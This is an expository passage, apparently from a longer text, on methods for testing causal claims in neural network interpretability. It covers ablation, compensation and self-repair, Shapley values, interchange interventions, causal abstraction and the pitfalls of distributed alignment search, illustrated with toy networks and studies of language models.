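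Vectors can also interfere with one another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined traits in pairs and found that the traits in some pairs weakened each other, but only when steering could change both. It therefore argues against treating a model's character as a set of traits that can be adjusted independently.

One way to limit the damage is to intervene only on runs that leave the normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles. It sets a threshold τ at the 25th percentile of s across 912,000 sampled responses. While the model runs, it replaces s with max(s, τ), so s changes only when it is below τ.

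The threshold τ depends on the responses used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds from English do not transfer to other languages. It calculates s for another language's mean activity and infers that the method would change nothing if this value is above the English τ. That inference can be wrong for individual runs. If s is 10 on half of the runs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 5, which is above a threshold of 3, but the method would still change every run on which s is 0.

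## Redundant units, compensation and joint removal

A hidden unit can be a cause of a network's output even if removing it changes nothing, because another unit may be enough to produce the same output. Suppose two units each output 1 on a certain input, and the network's output is

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

| Units set to 0 | a₁ + a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
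| Both | 0 | 0 |

When two units are redundant, a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both eliminates the output. Recording their activations doesn't help, because a unit with no outgoing connections could have the same activations and would also show no effect when removed.

### Causes that single removals miss

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Mueller uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Most intervention experiments rely on a counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither rock counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

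In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's never touches the bottle, but his would have broken it if she had missed. Preemption can also occur in a network where y = a₁ + a₂ and the second unit computes a₂ = 1 − a₁. While unit 1 outputs 1, unit 2 outputs 0. Removing unit 1 raises unit 2 to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Unit 2, the backup, may therefore have a mean activity of zero over ordinary inputs, so it could not be found by ranking units by activity.

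Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the units already known to matter and look for others that begin to have an effect. With overdetermination, it is unclear where to start. But as of 2024, nobody had shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. When units have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one unit has at least a small effect. That effect can still be below the researcher's threshold for calling a unit important.

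### Chains of causes

Single removals can also miss a unit at the start of a causal chain, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

A network has the same structure if unit B copies unit A and the output is y = 1 − A + B. When A is 1, B is also 1 and the output is 1. Setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 lowers the output to 0. Setting A to 0 also sets B to 0, and the output stays at 1.

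Dependence does pass along the chain if every path from A to the output goes through B and A alone can set B to any of its values. Mueller thinks single units will rarely meet these conditions, because each layer has many alternative paths. A search that keeps only units whose removal changes the output may therefore miss the units that explain an important unit's activity.

Mueller found such a gap in an explanation of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The explanation included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's next word. The new search found features for particular numbers, which fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. It also found features for numbered citations,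 which may only reflect the texts used. Searching for local causes fills gaps in an explanation but can add irrelevant detail.

### Direct and total effects

Compensation is a change in other parts of a network that makes up for a removed part. An experimenter can detect it by removing a unit in two ways. The total effect is the change in output when every later unit responds to the removal. The direct effect is the change when all the other units keep the values they had in the normal run. If Z is the unit, z′ its replacement value, M all the other units and m their normal values, then

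total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

Compensation is the total effect minus the direct effect. The table applies these definitions to the small networks above.

| Unit set to 0 | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| A unit with no outgoing connections | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1, when unit 2 is its silent backup | −1 | 0 |
| The silent backup | 0 | 0 |
| Either unit in min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 0 | 0 |
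| Unit A in 1 − A + B | +1 | 0 |

If removing a unit has a large direct effect but no total effect, something compensated for the removal, so the unit is not irrelevant. Zero direct and total effects don't establish that a unit is irrelevant, because silent backups and overdetermining units also have zero for both, as can a unit that influences the output only through other units.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. They applied resample ablation to one layer at a time and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next word. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since removing a layer should also remove information that later layers use, but the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts.

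When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. Some later layers of hidden units, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a model during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate.

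The two responses imply different things about what the removed part was doing. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a word's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early part also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The early part's net contribution was 0.3, which the total effect measures correctly. If a silent backup takes over instead, the early part was producing the full amount, and the total effect understates its role in the normal run. An experimenter can distinguish the cases by checking whether the later part's contribution rises from about zero, as a backup's would, or from a negative value, as in the subtraction example.

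### How compensation happens

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text in models of several families, removing single attention heads instead of whole layers. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3. They found compensation for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Compensation also varied greatly from one word to the next, so a head's average compensation is a poor guide to its compensation on a particular input.

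Some of this compensation requires no other unit to respond, because it comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by a scaling factor S. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the factor falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If no other part responds, the change in a word's score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × direct effect

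Suppose the original score is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. S/S′ also depends on the replacement value. Among the words where one head contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation and for all of them with zero ablation.

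Particular hidden units also account for some of the compensation. In the language model Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, often made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect. Which units compensate varies with the text. In a smaller model, no unit ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the words examined.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes another cause, which lies within attention itself.

 

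That 2025 paper starts from the fact that an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among positions in the text. If two positions hold the same information and each has a weight of 0.5, suppressing one raises the other's weight to 1, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each position's attention score is then close to zero, so a ranking based on gradients would also miss both.

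Training may not have selected for compensation. Rushing and Nanda warn that some of it may be a side effect of pushing a model into states it never normally reaches, as rescaling seems to be. They also suggest that many layers each reduce the error remaining in the model's current guess, so if one head fails to do a task, a later head may do it instead. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word, don't seem to have backups, which counts against this idea.

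### Removing a signal and restoring it

An experimenter who also runs the experiment in reverse can find overdetermining units without removing them in pairs. The usual experiment removes one unit's signal on a normal input. The reverse experiment restores one unit's normal activation on an altered input, where the behaviour is absent. In the table, both units output 1 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one.

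| Output | Fall when one signal is removed | Rise when one signal is restored | Fall when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a₁ + a₂): either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ × a₂: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a₁ + a₂)/2: effects add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They recommend searching a network both by restoring and by removing, then comparing the results. Connections found only by restoring belong to OR gates, those found only by removing belong to AND gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or the comparison will misclassify ADDER connections.

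For a single unit, the fall minus the rise is the interaction between that unit and the rest of the network. It is −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual removal experiment always includes this interaction, and that it disappears if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. They ranked attention heads by both methods, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the altered sentence differed from the normal one only in whether a noun was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.15 when a medium-sized GPT-2 completed sentences about Mary and John.

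Restoring signals can also miss heads that matter. On the Mary and John task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it assigned almost no importance to heads that detect a repeated name, because those heads matter only when others are active too. Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage. Replacing the activity of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered its preference for the right name by 3.68, less than replacing 26 of them did.

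Removing a unit can understate its role even if nothing compensates for the loss and the units' effects are additive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a network that decides by the sign of a sum. Suppose the sum is 0.5 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the outputs of three units. On input A, each unit outputs 1 and the sum is 3.5. On input B, each outputs −0.5 and the sum is −1.

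Setting one unit to zero on input B raises the sum to −0.5, which doesn't change the decision. Copying in that unit's activation from input A instead raises the sum to 0.5, which changes the decision. Zeroing measures the unit's level on input B (−0.5), while copying measures the difference between its activations on the two inputs (1.5), so neither result determines the other. Copying can also exaggerate a unit's importance. Copying any one of the three units changes the decision, which suggests that each can determine it alone, but zeroing any one of them leaves it unchanged. The tests in Khemais's paper use small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and a companion analysis covers a real pretrained model.

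When many parts are redundant, removing them together can do much more damage than predicted from removing each one alone. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that in small models trained to reverse or sort sequences, removing a group of early parts together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from the individual removals.

### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, assigns each unit a share of a result that several units produce together. An experimenter starts with every unit removed, puts them back one at a time, and records how much each adds to the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

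φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the number of units, the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of units restored before unit i, and v(S) is the output with only those units present. For y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), with both activations at 1, there are two orders.

| Order of return | Added by unit 1 | Added by unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then unit 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | 0 | 1 |
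| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each unit gets half the credit, although removing either one alone has no effect. The values always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with every unit removed, which is 1 here.

The AND gate gives the same values. The unit restored first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages one half. In the ADDER gate, each unit adds one half in either order. A Shapley value therefore shows that a unit shares responsibility, but not whether the network could work without it. A researcher who wants to know that should also report the effect of removing each unit alone.

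### Small activity, large contribution

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to test whether a unit's activity indicates its contribution. They calculated each unit's value at every moment of a changing output, so its contribution is a curve over time.

They first fed 30 sine waves of different frequencies and sizes into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it also doubled the total, each contribution doubled in size but kept its shape. When it passed the total through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1, the contributions changed shape.

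An example with two inputs explains the distortion. If both are 1, the output is tanh(2), or 0.96. Whichever input is restored first adds tanh(1), or 0.76, and the other adds 0.20, so each has a Shapley value of 0.48, the average over the two orders. If one input is 1 and the other is −1, the first has a Shapley value of 0.76. The contribution of an activation of 1 therefore depends on the other input at that moment.

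Fakhar and colleagues then studied an echo state network with 36 hidden units. In this kind of recurrent network, the connections between hidden units keep their random starting weights, and training adjusts only the readout weights, which combine the units' activations into the output. The network learned to continue a chaotic series, one that follows a fixed rule but never settles into a repeating pattern. After training, it took its own output as input.

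Unit 32 made a large contribution to the output, although its activations were between −0.0003 and 0.007, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by mean activity. Across the 36 units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from positive through zero to negative. Some units with very similar activity made quite different contributions.

The readout weights explain part of the mismatch. The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but widely in contribution, and the reverse was true of the unit with the smallest weight. As with rankings that multiply activation by gradient, a small activation can contribute a lot if its weight is large.

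Weights alone can't explain the range of correlations, because multiplying a curve by a constant leaves its correlation with the original at 1 or −1. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the rest to interactions between units. Removing a group of units changes how the remaining ones behave, and the Shapley value includes these changes.

The way Fakhar and colleagues removed units also affects this result. They cut all of a unit's connections and then retrained the readout weights to keep the network stable. The contributions therefore partly measure how well a retrained network performs without a unit. The monkeys with a silenced LIP similarly adapted over hundreds of trials. Fakhar and colleagues argue that retraining did not produce the pattern, because the pattern recurred in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. Those repetitions show that the pattern doesn't depend on one set of random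 weights, but they don't isolate the effect of retraining.

They measured the output curve, not its accuracy, so a unit could be assigned a large contribution even if removing it only delayed the series and the network still produced a good one. They found a similar mismatch in a second network, which generated waves of a chosen frequency. Both networks are tiny by current standards.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to choose which of 36 units to keep, so Fakhar and colleagues sampled random orders in which to restore the units. Each order of N units gives N groups to test, so 1,000 orders take up to 36,000 runs for this network and 10 million for a layer of 10,000 units. Many of those runs use a badly damaged network. A unit is equally likely to return at any place in the order, so runs in which at least half of the other units are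 missing get about half the weight in its value. A researcher who cares about the intact network may not want to weight those runs so heavily.

### Choosing which groups to remove

The small GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups in all, so a researcher needs a way to choose which groups to remove. Grouping units by selectivity will miss silent backups, as will any score based on single units in the intact network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a silent backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect until something else is removed.

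Their method starts with a set of parts already known to matter. For each remaining part u, it calculates

growth = size of u's effect with the known set removed − size of u's effect with the known set present

This takes two runs per part on each input, plus two shared reference runs. Gong and colleagues tested it on the three heads in GPT-2 that supply the right name on the Mary and John task. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ranking heads by growth placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact network. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, growth ranked a backup higher only about 40% of the time, so the result depended on which heads they removed,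 not just on how much they disturbed the model.

To check that the selected heads compensated, they removed the three main heads again and froze the eight heads with the most growth at their normal outputs. The preference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen instead. The method worked less well on other groups of heads. Growth correlated positively with measured compensation in eleven of twelve tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

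These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Rank the units by removing each one's signal from a normal run, and again by restoring it in an altered run. Keep units that score highly on either list. Inputs should vary enough to separate units with overlapping roles. Mueller gives the example of one unit for geographical terms and another for political terms, which may both promote the names of countries.

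2. Remove the units already known to matter, or the highest-ranked one if none is known, and measure the growth in every other unit's effect. Add the unit with the most growth to the removed set and repeat. This is a greedy search, which Mueller considers a reasonable compromise. Ten rounds over 144 heads take 1,395 removals, far fewer than testing every pair.

3. If no unit's effect grows, remove all the units that had large effects only when restored. A greedy search can fail when three units are each sufficient, as in min(1, a₁ + a₂ + a₃), because removing one still leaves two and no single further removal has an effect. Restoring signals identifies all three.

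4. Freeze the suspected backups at their normal values while the main units are missing. If performance falls further, the backups were compensating. Holding the scaling factor at its normal value as well shows how much of the compensation came from rescaling.

5. Repeat the joint removal on new inputs, and compare it with removing random groups of the same size from the same layers. Removing enough units will damage any network, so the chosen group should do clearly more damage to the behaviour in question than the random groups do, and little damage to unrelated behaviour.

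## Testing what a unit represents by swapping its activity between inputs

Removing a hidden unit, alone or with others, can show that a network relies on it, but not what it contributes. In the small network that answers 1 when A + B exceeds 5, unit A always outputs 5 and only unit B carries information about the right answer. But setting either unit to zero makes the network answer 0 every time, so removing them one at a time doesn't reveal this difference.

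An experimenter can tell the two units apart with an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. Doing this to A changes nothing, because its activation is 5 on both inputs. Doing it to B reverses the network's answer if the other input has the opposite answer.

### Turning a singular verb plural

Suppose a researcher claims that a unit in a language model represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. To test this, the researcher copies the unit's activation from one sentence into the network's run on another. The two sentences could be "the boy near the car", which the network should continue with "greets", and "the farmers near the tree", which it should continue with "greet". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call the sentence that supplies the activation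 the source and the sentence that receives it the base.

1. Run the network on the source, "the farmers near the tree", and store the unit's activation at the last word.
2. Run it on the base, "the boy near the car", and check that it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet".
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the unit's activation at the last word with the stored value and let the later layers respond.
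4. Compare the two verb forms again. If the claim is right, "greet" should now be more probable.

The sentences use different nouns to test whether the unit carries only number. If it does, the network should still treat the base as a sentence about a boy and a car after the swap, and its preferences between one verb and another should hardly change. In a transformer, later layers may also get the number from earlier words, where the unit still has its original activation. A swap at the last word can then fail even if the claim is right, so the experimenter should also try swapping at several positions together.

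### Interchange accuracy

The experimenter repeats the swap on many sentence pairs. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the claim predicts. For a number unit, the predicted verb always agrees with the source's subject.

A unit with no effect can score 50%. Suppose the network normally chooses the right verb in 90% of sentences, and in 50 of 100 pairs the two subjects are both singular or both plural. The unit scores 45 on those 50 pairs, because the right verb for the base is also the predicted one. It scores 5 on the other 50, where the network's ordinary mistakes match the prediction. Researchers should therefore report separately the pairs that differ in number, where the baseline is only 10%.

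Researchers should also swap activations in both directions. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, note that plural verb forms are almost always more frequent in English because most are identical to the infinitive. A network that has lost information about the subject may therefore default to the plural. If a researcher only inserted plural activations into singular sentences, this damage could look like a perfect result. Swapping in the other direction would reveal the damage, because a network that always predicts the plural would score 100% in the first direction and 0% in the second.

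### Inserting the class mean

The same experiment can test whether a unit's mean activity captures what the network uses. The experimenter repeats every swap, but inserts the unit's class mean instead of its activation on one source sentence. A singular sentence receives the mean over plural sentences, and vice versa.

Suppose the swap succeeds on 78 of 100 such pairs with single activations and on 77 with class means. This suggests that the unit's variation among plural sentences, and among singular ones, has little effect on the verb, and that one value per class is enough. If the swap succeeds on only 55 pairs with class means, averaging has probably discarded something the network uses.

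As an extreme example, a unit might output 2 or −2 equally often for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, while later units choose a plural verb whenever the activation is more than 1 away from zero. Inserting any activation from a plural input turns a singular verb plural, but inserting the plural mean has no effect because that mean is 0. A researcher who ranked units by selectivity would also miss this one, because both class means are 0.

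Setting a unit to its class mean can also control the verb more reliably than setting it to a single activation. If a unit outputs 1 or 5 equally often for plural subjects, and the verb becomes plural above 2, single activations succeed half of the time and their mean, 3, always succeeds. The mean is then a good setting for controlling the verb but a poor description of the unit's ordinary activity. The relevant test is whether the mean and the single activation have the same effect on each pair of inputs.

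Two methods with totals of 78 and 77 out of 100 can still disagree on many pairs. If no pair failed under both methods, the methods would disagree on 45 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +14 percentage points, so a substantial loss would still be possible. If they disagreed on only 5 pairs, the interval would run from about −3 to +5. With totals of 78 and 55, even the greatest possible disagreement gives an interval of about 8 to 38, so the loss is clear.

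A hundred pairs can reveal a large loss but may be too few to rule out a small one. To rule out a loss of more than 5 points when the observed difference is near zero, an experimenter needs about 150 pairs if the methods disagree on 10% of them, and about 700 if they disagree on 45%. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but sentences that reuse the same few nouns are not fully independent.

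The table lists the values to insert into a singular sentence. The experimenter should do the reverse for plural ones.

| Value inserted | Prediction if the class means capture the number signal |
|---|---|
| Activation from a plural sentence | Plural verb |
| Mean over plural sentences | Plural verb, on nearly the same pairs |
| Activation from another singular sentence | Singular verb |
| Mean over singular sentences | Singular verb |
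| Mean over both classes | Fewer changes of verb than with the class means, counting both directions |

The last row, mean ablation, measures how many verbs change simply because the unit's own signal has been removed. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the inserted mean carried a signal.

The class means should come from sentences that have the same structure as the test pairs but are not among them. The other nouns in these sentences should be plural equally often in both classes. If most of the plural subjects came with a plural second noun, as in "the boys near the cars", the plural mean would partly reflect the second noun. The experimenter should also repeat the procedure on randomly chosen units from the same layer.

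### The number units of 2019

Researchers have long suspected that single units carry grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues studied a recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia, with two hidden layers of 650 units each. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Units 776 and 988 stood out for their effect on accuracy. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 points.

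| Example | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |

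Removing unit 776 hurt performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on sentences with singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit.

These results suggest that the network lost the signal for the subject's number. With unit 988 set to zero, it chose the singular verb in about 54% of sentences like "the boy near the cars", which is close to chance. A successful swap to plural would have lowered that figure to far below 50%, because the network would consistently have chosen the plural verb "greet".

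Other evidence supports the interpretation. The model is an LSTM, a recurrent network in which each unit has a memory value C that it updates at every word:

C_new = f × C_old + i × C_candidate

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the unit keeps its old value and the current word has little effect on it. Lakretz and colleagues averaged the gates and memory values over the 600 sentences of each type and found that the number units stored a value at the subject and mostly kept it until the verb. The singular unit's value was below −1 for singular subjects, and its outgoing weights turned that negative value into support for singular verbs. Another unit, 1150, was active from subject to verb and had unusually strong connections to the number units' gates, which would let it control when both units hold their values.

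Lakretz and colleagues also trained a classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network. The classifier was accurate just after the subject but made errors around the second noun when the two nouns differed in number. Ten other units tracked the number of the most recent noun. Removing those ten hurt performance on simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. This explains why neither unit 776 nor unit 988 was needed for "the boy greets".

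Lakretz and colleagues didn't swap activations, but their results suggest that swapping one unit might not work. If an experimenter gave unit 776 its memory value from a plural sentence, unit 988 would still signal a singular subject, so the experimenter should swap both. Even then, the swap's accuracy might be well below 100%. The two units nearly always encoded the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the ten units that track the latest noun may have interfered.

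### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalizes this kind of test. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement and an alignment between hidden units and the algorithm's variables. For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, the subject's number, and a rule for choosing the matching verb. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results, as in the exact transformations used for averages.

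Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network built by hand to compare shapes. It receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

| | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
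| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
| Base, with the first decision taken from the source | No | No | True |

Four hidden units correspond to the first decision. When the experimenter copies their activations from the source into the base, the network outputs "true", although it outputs "false" for both inputs without the swap. If the swap only made the network behave as it does on the source, the output would still be "false", so this result is strong evidence that the four units carry the first decision. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

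The theory also clarifies what it means to replace many activations with one value. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment consists of ignoring some units, merging others into one variable, and merging values that play the same role. They borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson made it peck would be misleading, because scarlet would have done the same. Likewise, if activations of 4.1 and 5.3 both lead to a plural verb, the relevant cause is that the activation lies in the range that produces plural verbs. The class-mean test checks whether the mean also lies in that range. This goes beyond their swaps, which assign a meaning only to values that some input produces, because a unit may never output its mean.

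Ablation also fits into the theory, but it is a much weaker test. The algorithm it tests has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the experimenter has removed the part. It has no variable for grammatical number with the values "singular" and "plural", so the experiment cannot support a claim about what either value does. Resample ablation uses an activation from another input, as a swap does, but the experimenter does not predict which answer should follow.

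Geiger and colleagues make a similar distinction between swapping and steering. Successful swaps show that a researcher can control the network through a unit, but control doesn't imply that swaps would succeed. Adding 2 to unit A, for example, makes the network answer 1 every time, but swapping A's activation between inputs changes nothing because the activation is the same on every input.

### Alignments that fit any network

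A network may spread the subject's grammatical number over many units instead of keeping it in one. To test for this, researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates between inputs, convert back and run the rest of the network. With two units, for example, an experimenter could swap the sum of their activations and keep the difference. A popular method, distributed alignment search, learns the conversion by adjusting it until swaps give the predicted outputs.

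Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes uninformative if the conversion can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. They assume, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, and that an experimenter can produce every possible output by setting any one layer's activations. A sufficiently flexible conversion can therefore identify which inputs supplied the swapped values and return activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The network can then pass the test even if it solves the task in some other way.

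Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the Mary and John example, and an algorithm that records the order of the names. With a flexible conversion, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained language models with random weights. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also passed. With linear conversions, which only rotate or reflect the coordinates, accuracy came close to 100% just in a fully trained model. Otherwise, it roughly followed how well the model did the task.

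Part of the reply comes from the same paper. The theorem shows that a suitable conversion exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a learned conversion on names absent from its training data, and accuracy was low. They suggest that generalisation should be central to such tests. Restricting conversions to linear ones also helps, but they know of no principled way to choose the restriction, and even linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the network on the task.

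The objection is much weaker against a claim about one named unit, because the experimenter copies its activation directly and doesn't have to fit a conversion. But a single-unit test may fail in a network that represents number in a combination of units.

### Swaps that use a silent unit

Linear conversions can also mislead when a swap activates a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use for the task. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that swapping activity along a direction can produce the predicted change in output through such a pathway. This can happen in a network with three hidden units that outputs 2h₂ + h₃ and chooses a plural verb when the output is above zero.

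| | h₁ (no outgoing connections) | h₂ (normally silent) | h₃ (carries number) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular sentence, with h₁ + h₂ taken from the plural one | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, the experimenter sets the sum h₁ + h₂ to 1, as in the plural sentence, and keeps the difference h₁ − h₂ at −1. This forces h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and the output rises to 1, as it would for a plural subject. The experimenter might conclude that the network uses h₁ and h₂ to determine number, but the output does not depend on h₁, and no input activates h₂. Swapping either unit alone would not change the output.

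Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that swapping along directions is unsound in itself, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is the right one. Zhengxuan Wu and others were less concerned in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they held that using directions that later layers ignore doesn't necessarily make an intervention flawed.

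Which side is right depends on the claim. The swap correctly predicts what the network does when someone changes h₁ + h₂, which is all a researcher needs to control the verb. But it gives a wrong account of how the network chooses verbs on ordinary sentences. The intervention in the third row also activates a pathway that is inactive on every real input, which Grant and colleagues call a pernicious divergence.

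### Gender and verb number

In 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues described a version of the problem that doesn't need a silent pathway. They imagine adding a unit to a working language model. The unit records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot influence anything. Suppose it outputs −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", while another unit, which determines the verb, outputs −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones.

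An experimenter takes the sum of the two activations from "the woman next to the counter" and inserts it into "the man next to the counter", again keeping the difference. The sum rises from −4 to 2, the gender unit moves to 0 and the number unit moves from −1 to 2. The model then writes "are" after a singular subject, as if the subject's gender controlled the number of the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this sum a parasite feature because it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output.

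Looking for silent units would not catch this error, because the number unit is active in ordinary text. Running the model without intervention does catch it here, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". In less contrived cases, the false explanation may also predict the model's ordinary output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear conversions only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

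*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that a network and an algorithm can agree under every intervention without showing where in the network each variable is. The paper therefore requires a stricter match, in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, the concept's value can be computed from that block, and changing the block corresponds to changing the concept. By this standard, a number unit's activation should indicate the subject's number on ordinary sentences, and swapping that activation should change the number and nothing else.

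### Testing on new sentences

How far a result generalizes depends on the sentences tested. Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy on a mixed collection of natural sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues detected the singular unit's importance only in sentences they had constructed, especially those with a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb. A swap experiment that used only the natural sentences could also have failed to reveal it.

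A researcher can choose the unit using one set of nouns and sentence structures, then measure interchange accuracy on others. The class means should also come from the first set. If the means still work as well as single activations on new nouns, they are unlikely to depend on the particular words averaged. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much accuracy the search can produce by itself.

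Lakretz and colleagues repeated their key findings in models trained from different random starting weights and with different settings. This replication supports the broader claim that networks of this kind tend to develop number units. A researcher still has to find the units again in each network, because unit 776 need not have the same role in another network.
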